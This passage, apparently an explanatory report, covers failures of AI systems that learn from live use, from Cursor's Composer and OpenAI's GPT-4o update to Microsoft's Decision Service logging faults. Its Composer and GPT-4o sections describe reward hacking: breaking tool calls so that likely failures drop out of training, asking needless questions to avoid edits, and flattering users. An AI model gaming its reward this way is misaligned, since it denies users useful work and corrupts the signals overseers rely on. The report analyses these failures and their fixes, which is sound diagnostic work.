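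The formula also treats P, the mix of situations the model is used in, as fixed. In practice, P changes because accepted edits change the code and programmers change how they use a tool as they learn what it does well. Frequent retraining keeps the data recent, but it doesn't help the company identify which of these changes the model caused.

### What the live comparison measured

Cursor tested live training on an earlier version, Composer 1.5, with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions of a product and compares the results. Jackson and colleagues reported these changes:

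| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits remain in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay before a response | −10.3% |

These are the company's own figures, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are also close to what live training rewards, so their improvement is evidence that training achieved its immediate aim, but weaker evidence that programmers ended up with better software.

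A model can improve the first measure, the share of its edits that remain, by avoiding difficult work. Suppose Composer receives 50 easy requests, where 80% of its edits would remain, and 50 hard ones, where 20% would. If it edits every time, 50 of its 100 edits remain. If it edits only on the easy requests, 40 of 50 remain. The share rises from 50% to 80%, although users get ten fewer useful edits. Both failures that Cursor disclosed involved this kind of avoidance.

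### Broken tool calls

Composer acts by issuing tool calls, which tell the editor to do things such as read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer began to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data.

With invented rewards of 1 for success and −1 for failure, a proper attempt with a success rate of p earns 2p − 1 on average, while a discarded attempt contributes nothing.

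| Chance of success | Proper attempt | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |

When a proper attempt has less than a 50% chance of success, a broken call has a higher expected reward. Training can make broken calls more likely without rewarding them directly. Each failed attempt makes proper attempts at similar tasks less likely, and because the probabilities of all the model's possible actions add up to 1, the alternatives, including broken calls, become more likely.

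Discarding the examples would also make the training records look better. In the example above of 50 easy and 50 hard requests, a model that broke its calls on every hard request would leave records of only the easy ones, with a success rate of 80%. A lender's repayment records have a similar gap, but here the missing examples encouraged the model to fail.

Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. In the table, a proper attempt then does at least as well as a broken call, whatever the chance of success. Jackson and colleagues describe the fix but not how they noticed the problem. The flaw was in the design of the reward, since the software discarded invalid calls as its designers had intended.

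A related choice is whether to train on attempts that exceed the maximum length. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites one experiment in which discarding these attempts made a model's answers lengthen too quickly, and another in which it improved short and medium-length reasoning. Cursor saw no benefit from discarding them in small trials and kept them in the training data for Composer 2.

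### Questions in place of edits

The second failure was harder to recognise because the behaviour was sometimes useful. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. It learned to postpone risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward favoured asking more questions even when they no longer helped. Without a correction, the share of responses that included edits would have dropped sharply.

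Cursor has not published the exact reward, but a simple version shows the problem. Suppose an edit that remains in the code earns 1, an edit that the user removes earns −1, and a question earns 0. If a request is clear but an edit has only a 40% chance of success, editing earns −0.2 on average, so asking earns more even though the user has nothing to clarify. If an unnecessary question earned −0.3 instead, editing would be better whenever its chance of success exceeded 35%.

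Tab's reward for doing nothing is also zero, but there the zero is useful because a programmer who gets no suggestion can keep typing. When Composer responds to a request for a change with an unnecessary question, the programmer has to answer it and wait. The appropriate reward for not acting therefore depends on how much inaction inconveniences the user.

Cursor noticed the decline by monitoring how often Composer edited code, then changed the reward, which stabilised the rate. Cursor could detect that Composer was avoiding edits from the edit rate, but not from the average quality of the remaining edits. Fewer edits would also have given Cursor less evidence about which edits users wanted.

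Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the developers did not intend. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes it more likely, because a model can exploit every step from recording data to calculating the reward, but also easier to catch, because real users complain when the product does not help them. The two disclosed failures support the first claim but only partly support the second, since a complaint helps only if it affects the reward or a measure that someone checks.

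Reward hacking also occurs without live users. While training Composer 2 in simulated sessions, Cursor saw the model start leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or stop using any tool except the terminal. The company sometimes added new rewards to correct such behaviour. For Composer 2.5, it used 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In one example, the model had to restore a feature that had been deleted from a program, and automatic tests supplied the reward. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), the larger training effort led to more reward hacking, which the company diagnosed with automated monitoring tools.

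Live training may become harder as assistants take on longer jobs. Composer gets feedback within an hour in most sessions, but Jackson and colleagues expect future users to return every few hours or less often. They think this feedback will be clearer because users will judge a finished result. It will also be less frequent, so it could take longer to collect enough data to notice a mistake in the reward.

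### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including some that affected the model's memory of past conversations, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

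Changes that are harmless separately can combine in this way when training adds up weighted rewards. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval has a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

$$\text{candid}=0.8-0.3w,\qquad \text{flattering}=0.6+0.3w$$

The flattering answer scores higher than the candid one once w exceeds one third. Suppose w starts at 0 and two changes each raise it by 0.2. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, 0.74 to 0.66, but together they put the flattering answer ahead, 0.72 to 0.68. Training then keeps making flattering answers more common, so a small change in the weights can have a large effect on the finished model.

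OpenAI's tests before release did not reveal the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Those tests used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, direct comparisons and usage patterns, so they relied on much the same kind of user approval as the new reward. Such tests can confirm that training increased approval, but not whether approval is a good guide to what helps users.

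Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the team responsible for the model's tone had found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. The Decoder also reported that the version won its A/B tests because users returned more often.

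OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. The Decoder noted that the earlier version also had problems with sycophancy, so the update was not the only cause.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results were good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company attributed the failure to relying too much on short-term feedback and said it planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring over a longer period may help if users come to regret acting on flattering advice, but not if the measure is simply whether they return, since people may return to a product because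 it flatters them.

More seriously, training on approval could encourage a model to manipulate vulnerable users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) examined this in experiments that combined two established training methods. The paper notes that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to take very harmful actions happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. In one case, the chatbot's behaviour resembled what the experiments had produced. This evidence is suggestive, but it does not establish that the training caused those cases.

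### Release decisions as a feedback loop

OpenAI trained the GPT-4o update as a batch, released it and withdrew it within days, so the episode shows the effect of a poor reward signal more clearly than that of an unstable feedback loop. There is no evidence that users' approval of one day's flattery made the next day's model more flattering.

A company can create a slower feedback loop through its release decisions. A forum post, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them*, argues that releasing an update only when it improves user retention works much like a step of reinforcement learning. The company keeps changes that increase retention and discards the others, whatever their original purpose.

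For example, suppose half of a company's candidate updates make its model slightly more flattering and half make it slightly less so. If the first kind passes the A/B test 80% of the time and the second kind 20%, then 80% of the released updates increase flattery. After ten releases, the model is on average six steps more flattering than at the start, even if nobody trained it to flatter. This drift can happen without thumbs-up data in the training reward, so removing that data would not be enough to prevent it.

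### When users adapt to the model

In both products, the reward failed to capture what users wanted. Better rewards alone may not solve the problem, because retraining can fail even when the AI and its users have the same goals. *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics* (Banihashem, Collina and colleagues, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026) shows this in a theoretical model where users adapt their behaviour to the AI, a prompt does not fully reveal what its author wants, and the company retrains greedily, without exploration.

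They identify two failures. In the first, the system settles on an outcome worse than the best Nash equilibrium because it explores too little. This happens with positive probability in every instance of their model. In the second, the system ends up worse than it started. This happens only in some instances, though not just in isolated special cases.

Users' adaptation can contribute. Suppose, for example, that 70% of a coding assistant's users want a quick fix and 30% want a full rewrite. They can type "fix this" or the slightly longer "rewrite this properly". If the assistant follows each prompt literally, everyone gets what they want.

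If the assistant answers both prompts with a quick fix, users who want a rewrite gain nothing from the longer prompt, so they type "fix this" as well. The company then collects data only on that prompt, and because a quick fix is the right answer to it 70% of the time, retraining changes nothing. Neither the users nor the assistant can do better by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, but 30% of users don't get what they want.

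The assistant could fall into this state even if it started with the better behaviour. Suppose users who get the rewrite they want approve of it 80% of the time, and the company retrains after only three reactions. About 10% of the time, at least two of the three will be negative, so the observed approval rate will be one third or less. If the company initially estimates that a quick fix would get 50% approval, greedy retraining will then make the assistant respond to the longer prompt with quick fixes.

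If users kept typing the longer prompt, their disapproval would soon lower the estimate for quick fixes and bring the rewrites back. But once they notice that the prompt no longer helps, they sensibly stop typing it, so the assistant no longer gets the evidence it needs to correct the mistake.

The greedy sellers in the pricing case were guaranteed to learn when their problem had no decoys. In Banihashem and colleagues' model, the first failure has a positive probability in every case. That probability can be very small, though, and a result about a stylised model does not show how often commercial assistants settle on poor behaviour. It does show that a perfectly aligned reward would not be enough to guarantee a good outcome. A company would also need to try some answers that its current data do not favour, and keep trying them long enough for users to notice.

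### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

A developer can also change a language model's behaviour without changing its weights, by letting the system rewrite its own prompt. Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) studied one such system, Pythia, in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*. Its feedback came from clinicians' labels on 400 medical notes, not from users' reactions. Pythia used half of the notes to revise its prompts, and the other half served as a validation set.

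Pythia started with only the name of a symptom, such as "brain fog", a term for the memory and concentration problems that can follow Covid-19. A language model used a prompt to decide whether each note mentioned the symptom. Pythia then calculated the prompt's sensitivity (the share of true cases it found) and specificity (the share of other notes it correctly rejected). If sensitivity was too low, one set of agents analysed the missed cases and added signs to look for. If specificity was too low, another set analysed the false alarms and added exclusions.

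The corrections could overshoot. A prompt with more exclusions produced fewer false alarms but missed true cases, and the attempt to recover those cases upset the balance between false alarms and missed cases again. For brain fog, sensitivity on the validation notes swung between 1.0 and 0.0 over seven versions of the prompt, and the third and sixth versions found no cases.

This failure was not visible in accuracy, the share of all notes classified correctly, because only about 3% of notes mentioned brain fog, or roughly six of the 200 in the validation set. A prompt that rejected every note would be right 97% of the time. One that missed all six cases and raised four false alarms would still be right on 190 notes, or 95%. With so few cases, each one changes sensitivity by about 17 percentage points, so a small change in wording can have a large effect on it.

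Cagan and colleagues also used the F1 score, which is more informative for rare symptoms:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{cases found}}{2\times\text{cases found}+\text{false alarms}+\text{cases missed}}$$

It is zero when the system finds no cases, however many other notes it rejects correctly. The validation scores were:

| Symptom | Share of notes | First version | Seventh version | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
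| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.44 (second) |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.72 (first) |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.76 (sixth) |

Cagan and colleagues conclude that instability was worse for rarer symptoms. Sensitivity swung most for brain fog, but the F1 scores only partly fit this pattern. F1 fell more for shortness of breath than for chest pain, although shortness of breath was about twice as common. Three symptoms are too few to establish how instability depends on frequency.

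The researchers tried two remedies. In the first, a guiding agent told Pythia to change direction whenever a new version failed to improve. For brain fog, this raised the best F1 score on the development notes to 0.47, but the score on the validation notes was zero. The guidance had fitted Pythia to the few cases in the development notes, which did not help it recognise new ones. In the second, a selector agent waited for all seven versions, then chose the one with the best score on the development notes. This avoided the collapse, with validation scores of 0.25, 0.72 and 0.75.

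For all three symptoms, however, the selector chose the first version, so it succeeded by discarding every later revision. Stopping after the first version would have given the same results. This is good evidence for keeping earlier versions available, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but little evidence that repeated self-revision was useful. The reported 331% improvement for brain fog is also relative to a weak baseline, an expert word list that flagged every note.

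*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), the research group's account for general readers from Massachusetts General Hospital, reports that the guiding agent made the oscillations worse. According to the paper, the agent reduced oscillation on the development notes but increased overfitting, meaning the prompts suited those notes too closely. The difference matters because smaller corrections might reduce overshooting but would not make six cases representative of all patients.

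The experiment used fixed records from one institution, so Pythia's decisions did not affect later notes or their labels. It shows that a system can destabilise itself while revising its instructions, but not how such a system would behave when its decisions affect patients and the records clinicians write about them.

The failures in Composer and GPT-4o are rule-dependent. They resulted from how training scored users' reactions, and Cursor corrected Composer's failures by changing the reward while continuing to train on live use.

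## Microsoft's Decision Service: telling software faults from faults of the method

Cursor's software discarded invalid tool calls by design, so the fix was to change the reward. But a self-updating system can also fail because the surrounding software records the wrong data, even when its reward and learning rule are sound. Researchers and engineers at Microsoft had seen several attempts at online learning fail, many of them for this reason. In response, they built the Decision Service, a general-purpose system described in *A Multiworld Testing Decision Service* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016).

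The service picks one action from a list, such as which news story to put at the top of a web page. It works in a loop of four steps: explore, log, learn and deploy. To explore, it usually takes the action its current policy recommends but sometimes picks one at random. It then logs the context (what it knew about the visitor), the action, the probability with which it chose that action, and the reward. A learning program uses these records to improve the policy, and the service deploys the new version. Agarwal and colleagues observe that most machine-learning projects concentrate on learning and deployment and neglect exploration and logging.

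### Weighting by the inverse of the probability

The service logs the probability because it shows some actions much more often than others. To estimate how well a policy π would have done, it uses only the rounds in which π would have taken the logged action, and divides each reward by the probability of that action:

$$\hat\mu(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{\mathbf{1}\{\pi(x_t)=a_t\}\;r_t}{p_t}$$

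Here xₜ is the context, aₜ the action, rₜ the reward and pₜ the probability with which the system chose that action. The indicator **1** equals 1 when the policy being evaluated would choose the logged action and 0 otherwise. An action chosen a tenth of the time appears in the log a tenth as often as it would if it were always chosen, so each of its rewards counts ten times. The same weighting could correct patrol records for how often officers visited each area.

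The service can use one log to evaluate many policies, including ones nobody had thought of when it collected the data. An A/B test needs a separate group of users for each policy. Agarwal and colleagues cite a realistic case in which the data needed for 21 A/B tests would be enough to evaluate a billion policies.

The method cannot evaluate an action whose probability was zero, and its estimates are noisy for actions with small probabilities. For example, if a service chooses at random among 20 articles a third of the time, a click on an article that appears only through these random choices counts as about 60 clicks.

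### A good article that looks bad

Suppose a website shows article A to 10% of its visitors and article B to the other 90%. Visitors click on A 10% of the time and on B 4% of the time, but a bug logs the probability of showing A as 0.5 instead of 0.1.

| Per 1,000 visitors | Article A | Article B |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 100 | 900 |
| Clicks | 10 | 36 |
| Estimated click rate, correct log | 10% | 4% |
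| Estimated click rate, faulty log | 2% | 4% |

Each click on A should count ten times but counts only twice, so the learner estimates A's value at one fifth of the true figure and keeps favouring B. The site gets clicks from 4.6% of visitors, but would get them from 9.4% if it favoured A as strongly as it now favours B. More data would only make the wrong estimate more precise. To an observer, the system would seem to have stopped learning too early, like the greedy seller, but it does explore and its algorithm is sound.

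A slightly different bug makes the system keep favouring whichever article it favoured first. If the software logs a probability of 0.5 for every decision, the article that gets 90% of the visitors looks 1.8 times as good as it really is, and the other looks a fifth as good as it really is. The estimates are 7.2% for B and 2% for A when B has the larger share, and 0.8% for B and 18% for A when A has it.

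A simple check catches both bugs. When an action's logged probability is constant, engineers divide the share of rounds in which the system took the action by that probability. The result should be close to 1, but for A in the table it is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. When the logged probability, p, varies between rounds, they add up 1/p over the rounds in which the system took the action and divide by the total number of rounds. This result should also be close to 1.

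### Faults in what the system records

Agarwal and colleagues had also seen software log the wrong action. On a news site, an editor may replace the story the service chose. If the log pairs the editor's story with the probability the service gave that story, the weights are wrong. For example, if the service gives a story a probability of 2% and editors impose it on 10% of visitors, the story appears about 12% of the time and its estimated click rate is nearly six times too high.

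Another fault occurs when the system's random choice leaks into the information it learns from. Suppose ten articles each have a click rate of 2%, the service shows them equally often, and the training data mark the one shown each time. A policy of "pick the marked article" matches every record, and each click counts ten times, so its estimated click rate is 20%. No real policy could do better than 2%, and this one cannot run because the mark is added only after the service chooses. This is a case of confusion, because the learner has treated the system's choice as information about the visitor.

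Agarwal and colleagues simulated both faults with a day's data from Microsoft's news site MSN. They trained a policy on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. With correct data, the click rate estimated during training was about 1.1 times the rate on the test data. The estimate was three times the test rate when the probabilities were wrong, as if editors had overridden 10% of decisions, and nearly 8.7 times the test rate with the leaked choice.

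Logs can also be wrong because they point to information that later changes. If a record contains only a link to a visitor's reading history, that history may include the clicked article by the time the learner reads it.

### Lost, mismatched and late rewards

A reward often reaches the system separately from the decision that produced it, and software can attach it to the wrong decision. In the two-article example, if half of all rewards went to randomly chosen decisions, the estimated click rates would be 7.3% for A and 4.3% for B. A would still rank first, but the gap would be half its true size, so the learner would need about four times as much data to detect it. If every reward went to a random decision, both articles would appear to have a click rate of 4.6%, and the system could not learn which was better.

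Late rewards cause a different error when software treats them as zero. Suppose a shop recommends either a cheap lamp, which 4% of customers buy at once, or an expensive one, which 6% buy, though half of those buyers wait a day. If the software logs a zero for every customer who hasn't bought within an hour, the expensive lamp appears to sell only 3% of the time, and the system recommends the cheap one. If the same share of rewards were late for both lamps, the estimates would be too low but the ranking would be right.

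Waiting longer would fix the ranking but slow the learning. The one-hour cutoff is an implementation fault if the designers asked the software to count sales within a week, but if they asked for an hour, they chose the wrong reward.

Late rewards can mislead a system even when none are lost. If software passes on each click immediately but waits ten minutes before recording that a visitor did not click, the learner receives only clicks for the first ten minutes. The Decision Service avoids this by holding every decision for the same length of time, whether or not a reward has arrived.

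### How the service prevents these faults, and how it performed

The Decision Service handles all random choices and logging in a single client library. The library saves the context, action and probability under a unique key at the moment of the decision, so neither later database changes nor an editor's override can alter the record. A separate component uses the key to attach the reward. An editor's override counts as part of the outside world's response to the service's choice, and it does not bias the estimates as long as the editors' habits stay the same.

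On MSN's home page, the service chose among stories that editors had already selected. It explored on 33% of decisions, waited ten minutes for clicks and deployed a new policy every five minutes. In a two-week A/B test in December 2015, its click rate was more than 25% higher than that of the editors' ordering, which had beaten several earlier attempts at machine learning. The daily improvement ranged from 18% to 55%. Two longer-term measures, visits per user and the length of visits, held steady or rose.

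These are Microsoft's own figures, but they come from an A/B test that did not rely on inverse-probability weighting, so they are good evidence that the whole loop worked. Agarwal and colleagues also checked the weighting directly for three simple policies on two days, and its estimates were within 2.5% of the click rates measured in a separate control group.

The first MSN experiment went badly because the team had coded a click as 0 and no click as −1, instead of 1 and 0. Both codings rank articles identically, but inverse-probability weighting is much noisier when most rewards are not zero. For an article with a 2% click rate and a 10% chance of being shown, the team's coding makes the variance about 44 times as large, so the learner needs about 44 times as much data for the same precision. This failure is harder to classify, but the software did what its designers had specified, so it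 was a weakness of the method. The team later changed the learning algorithms to compensate.

Microsoft publicly announced the service in July 2016 and released a version called Custom Decision Service as a public preview in May 2017. According to Microsoft Research's *Real World Reinforcement Learning* (2019), this became Personalizer, part of the Azure cloud platform. Microsoft's *Configure the Personalizer learning behavior* says customers could not create new Personalizer resources from 20 September 2023, and gives 1 October 2026 as the retirement date. It recommends moving to learning-loop, an open-source project.

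### Running the system in a simulator

When a live system fails, engineers can run the whole Decision Service on one machine and connect it to simulated users whose click rates they set. If it learns to choose option B even though option A has the higher simulated click rate, real users cannot be the cause. The engineers can then write a short, separate program that uses the same learning rule. If that program learns to choose A, the production software probably has a bug. If it also chooses B, the learning rule is more likely the cause, although both programs could share a mistake.

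Success in a simulator is weaker evidence. Simulated users with fixed click rates cannot reveal a failure that depends on people's reactions. Detecting rare failures also takes many runs. The shop owner who had 25 trial days before trusting the greedy rule still had a 0.2% chance of settling on the wrong price. It would take about 1,500 simulated shops to have a 95% chance of seeing this happen at least once.

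### Replaying the log

The Decision Service saves enough information to repeat a live run exactly. It generates its random choices from each decision's key, so it can reproduce them later. It also records which policy made each decision, the order in which the learner processed the data, and each time the learner reset its step size. Agarwal and colleagues say that being able to repeat runs helped them fix numerous problems at MSN.

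If a replay produces a different policy from the live one, the production software has lost, reordered or altered something. If the policies match, the live learner ran its code correctly on the data it received, but the code or the data may still be wrong. For example, a replay of the two-article log with 0.5 in place of 0.1 would reproduce the preference for B. Running a separate implementation on the same log can expose errors in the learning code, but not in the log.

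A large gap between estimated and live performance suggests a logging fault, as in the MSN simulations, but a change in the world may also cause one. A policy trained on one day of MSN data achieved only 73% of the click rate of a freshly trained policy the next day, and 46% the day after that, as new articles replaced old ones. A replay also cannot show how users would have reacted to a different series of decisions.

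### Freezing the deployed model

Another test keeps the deployed model fixed while a second model learns from the same data without making any decisions. If the second model settles but then oscillates or diverges once it is deployed, its own decisions are probably part of the cause. The frozen-generator control, which showed that a language model was damaged by learning from its own changing output, relied on the same reasoning. If the second model is unstable while the deployed one is fixed, the likelier causes are changes in the outside world, an unsuitable learning rule or a software fault.

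In the road example, if the service kept publishing a forecast of 5 minutes, a second model whose forecasts were not published would learn to predict the observed delay of 4 minutes and stay there, which the live version does not do. This difference suggests that feedback causes the live version's behavior. But the second model's accuracy is misleading, because publishing its forecast would change the delay.

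Freezing the model also stops the software from installing new versions, so the failure would stop whether feedback or an installation bug caused it. Engineers can check for a bug by repeatedly reinstalling the frozen model. If the failure returns, the installation software is at fault.

Personalizer offered a more limited version of this test, called apprentice mode. The customer's existing system kept making the decisions, and the model learned only to imitate them, without using rewards. This could show that contexts and actions were reaching the learner, but not that it would use rewards correctly.

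### Randomising a share of decisions

Engineers can measure each action's value directly by keeping a small share of decisions random. If visitors click on A 10% of the time in the random group but the system estimates 2%, the estimate is wrong. Feeding the random group's results to the learner helps identify the cause. This would correct the estimate if a greedy system had stopped trying A, but not if the system still divided A's rewards by the wrong probability.

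If the system's estimates match the results from the random group but users are still dissatisfied, the problem may be the reward. GPT-4o's flattering answers might have done well in such a test because users liked them.

Random decisions need enough traffic to be useful. Measuring one article's 10% click rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes 900 showings, so 20 articles need 18,000 random decisions. Random decisions also cannot show what would happen if everyone received the same action. If discounts are random, for instance, customers who see the full price today may still learn to wait for a discount.

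### Changing the step size and the delay

If halving the step size makes an oscillation die out, the original corrections were probably too large for the feedback strength or delay. If the system settles on the same wrong answer at every step size, the cause is more likely to be a biased log or a stuck greedy rule. In the two-article example, the faulty log leads the learner to value A at 2% whatever the step size.

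Engineers can also add a known delay and see whether the swings become wider and slower. If they do, the system is sensitive to delay, but the test doesn't show whether its existing delay comes from slow outcomes, such as loan repayments, or from a software problem, such as an overloaded queue. The length of the swings can be a clue, since longer delays produce longer swings. Suppose engineers believe that data arrive one round late, but the swings last about 22 rounds, as they would at the edge of stability with a delay of five. They should then compare when each decision was made with when the learner received its result.

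A smaller step can also hide a fault without removing it. If a programmer has reversed the sign of the correction, every update moves the model away from the right answer. Smaller steps only slow this down, which could look like a fix in a short trial.

### Detecting feedback with added noise

The tests above require engineers to freeze, simulate or slow down a system, which can be difficult if many other programs depend on it. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2014), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, propose adding a little random noise to each published prediction and checking whether the noise affects the next prediction. In their example, a search engine promotes results it predicts to be news. Promotion brings more clicks, and the classifier treats clicks as a sign of news, so its next prediction is higher.

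The noise added to today's predictions is unrelated to anything else about a news story, so if tomorrow's predictions vary with it, today's must have influenced them. Comparing the two days' predictions without the noise would not reveal this influence, because a popular story scores highly on both days anyway.

When the effect is a straight line, its slope β is the feedback strength. Let νᵢ be the noise added to prediction i, and y′ᵢ the next prediction for the same item, measured from the average. The estimate and its approximate standard error are

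$$\hat\beta=\frac{\sum_i \nu_i\,y'_i}{\sum_i \nu_i^2},\qquad \text{standard error}\approx\frac{\sigma_{y'}}{\sigma_\nu\sqrt{n}}$$

where the σs are standard deviations and n is the number of items. With 100,000 items, natural variation of 1 and added noise of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.03. A slope of 0.5, as in the watch-time example, would be unmistakable, but a slope of 0.03 would be indistinguishable from zero. Subtracting the part of tomorrow's prediction that today's already explains makes the test more sensitive. If that removes three quarters of the natural variance, the standard error halves.

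Wager and colleagues extend the method to curved effects and sudden jumps, which can occur when a classifier's score passes the threshold for promoting a result. Their pilot used a classifier from a working search engine that was about to be connected more closely to other predictive systems. They took about 100,000 records from the search engine's logs, used half to fit the classifier, and added artificial feedback to the other half over five simulated periods. They did not look for feedback in live traffic.

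The method recovered the approximate shape of the feedback, including the jump, even though the artificial feedback did not follow the additive form the method assumes. This is encouraging evidence that the calculation works on realistic data, but it does not show whether the live search engine had any feedback.

A positive result in a live system would show that predictions affect later predictions, but not how. The effect might come through users' behaviour, another program, or a bug that copies the model's output into its own input data. A negative result would not rule out effects that are too small to detect, take longer than one period to appear, or spread from one item to others, as when a forecast for one road changes the traffic on a neighbouring road.

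The logging and reward-matching failures are software faults, because the same learning rule works once the system records the right probabilities and matches each reward to the decision that produced it.
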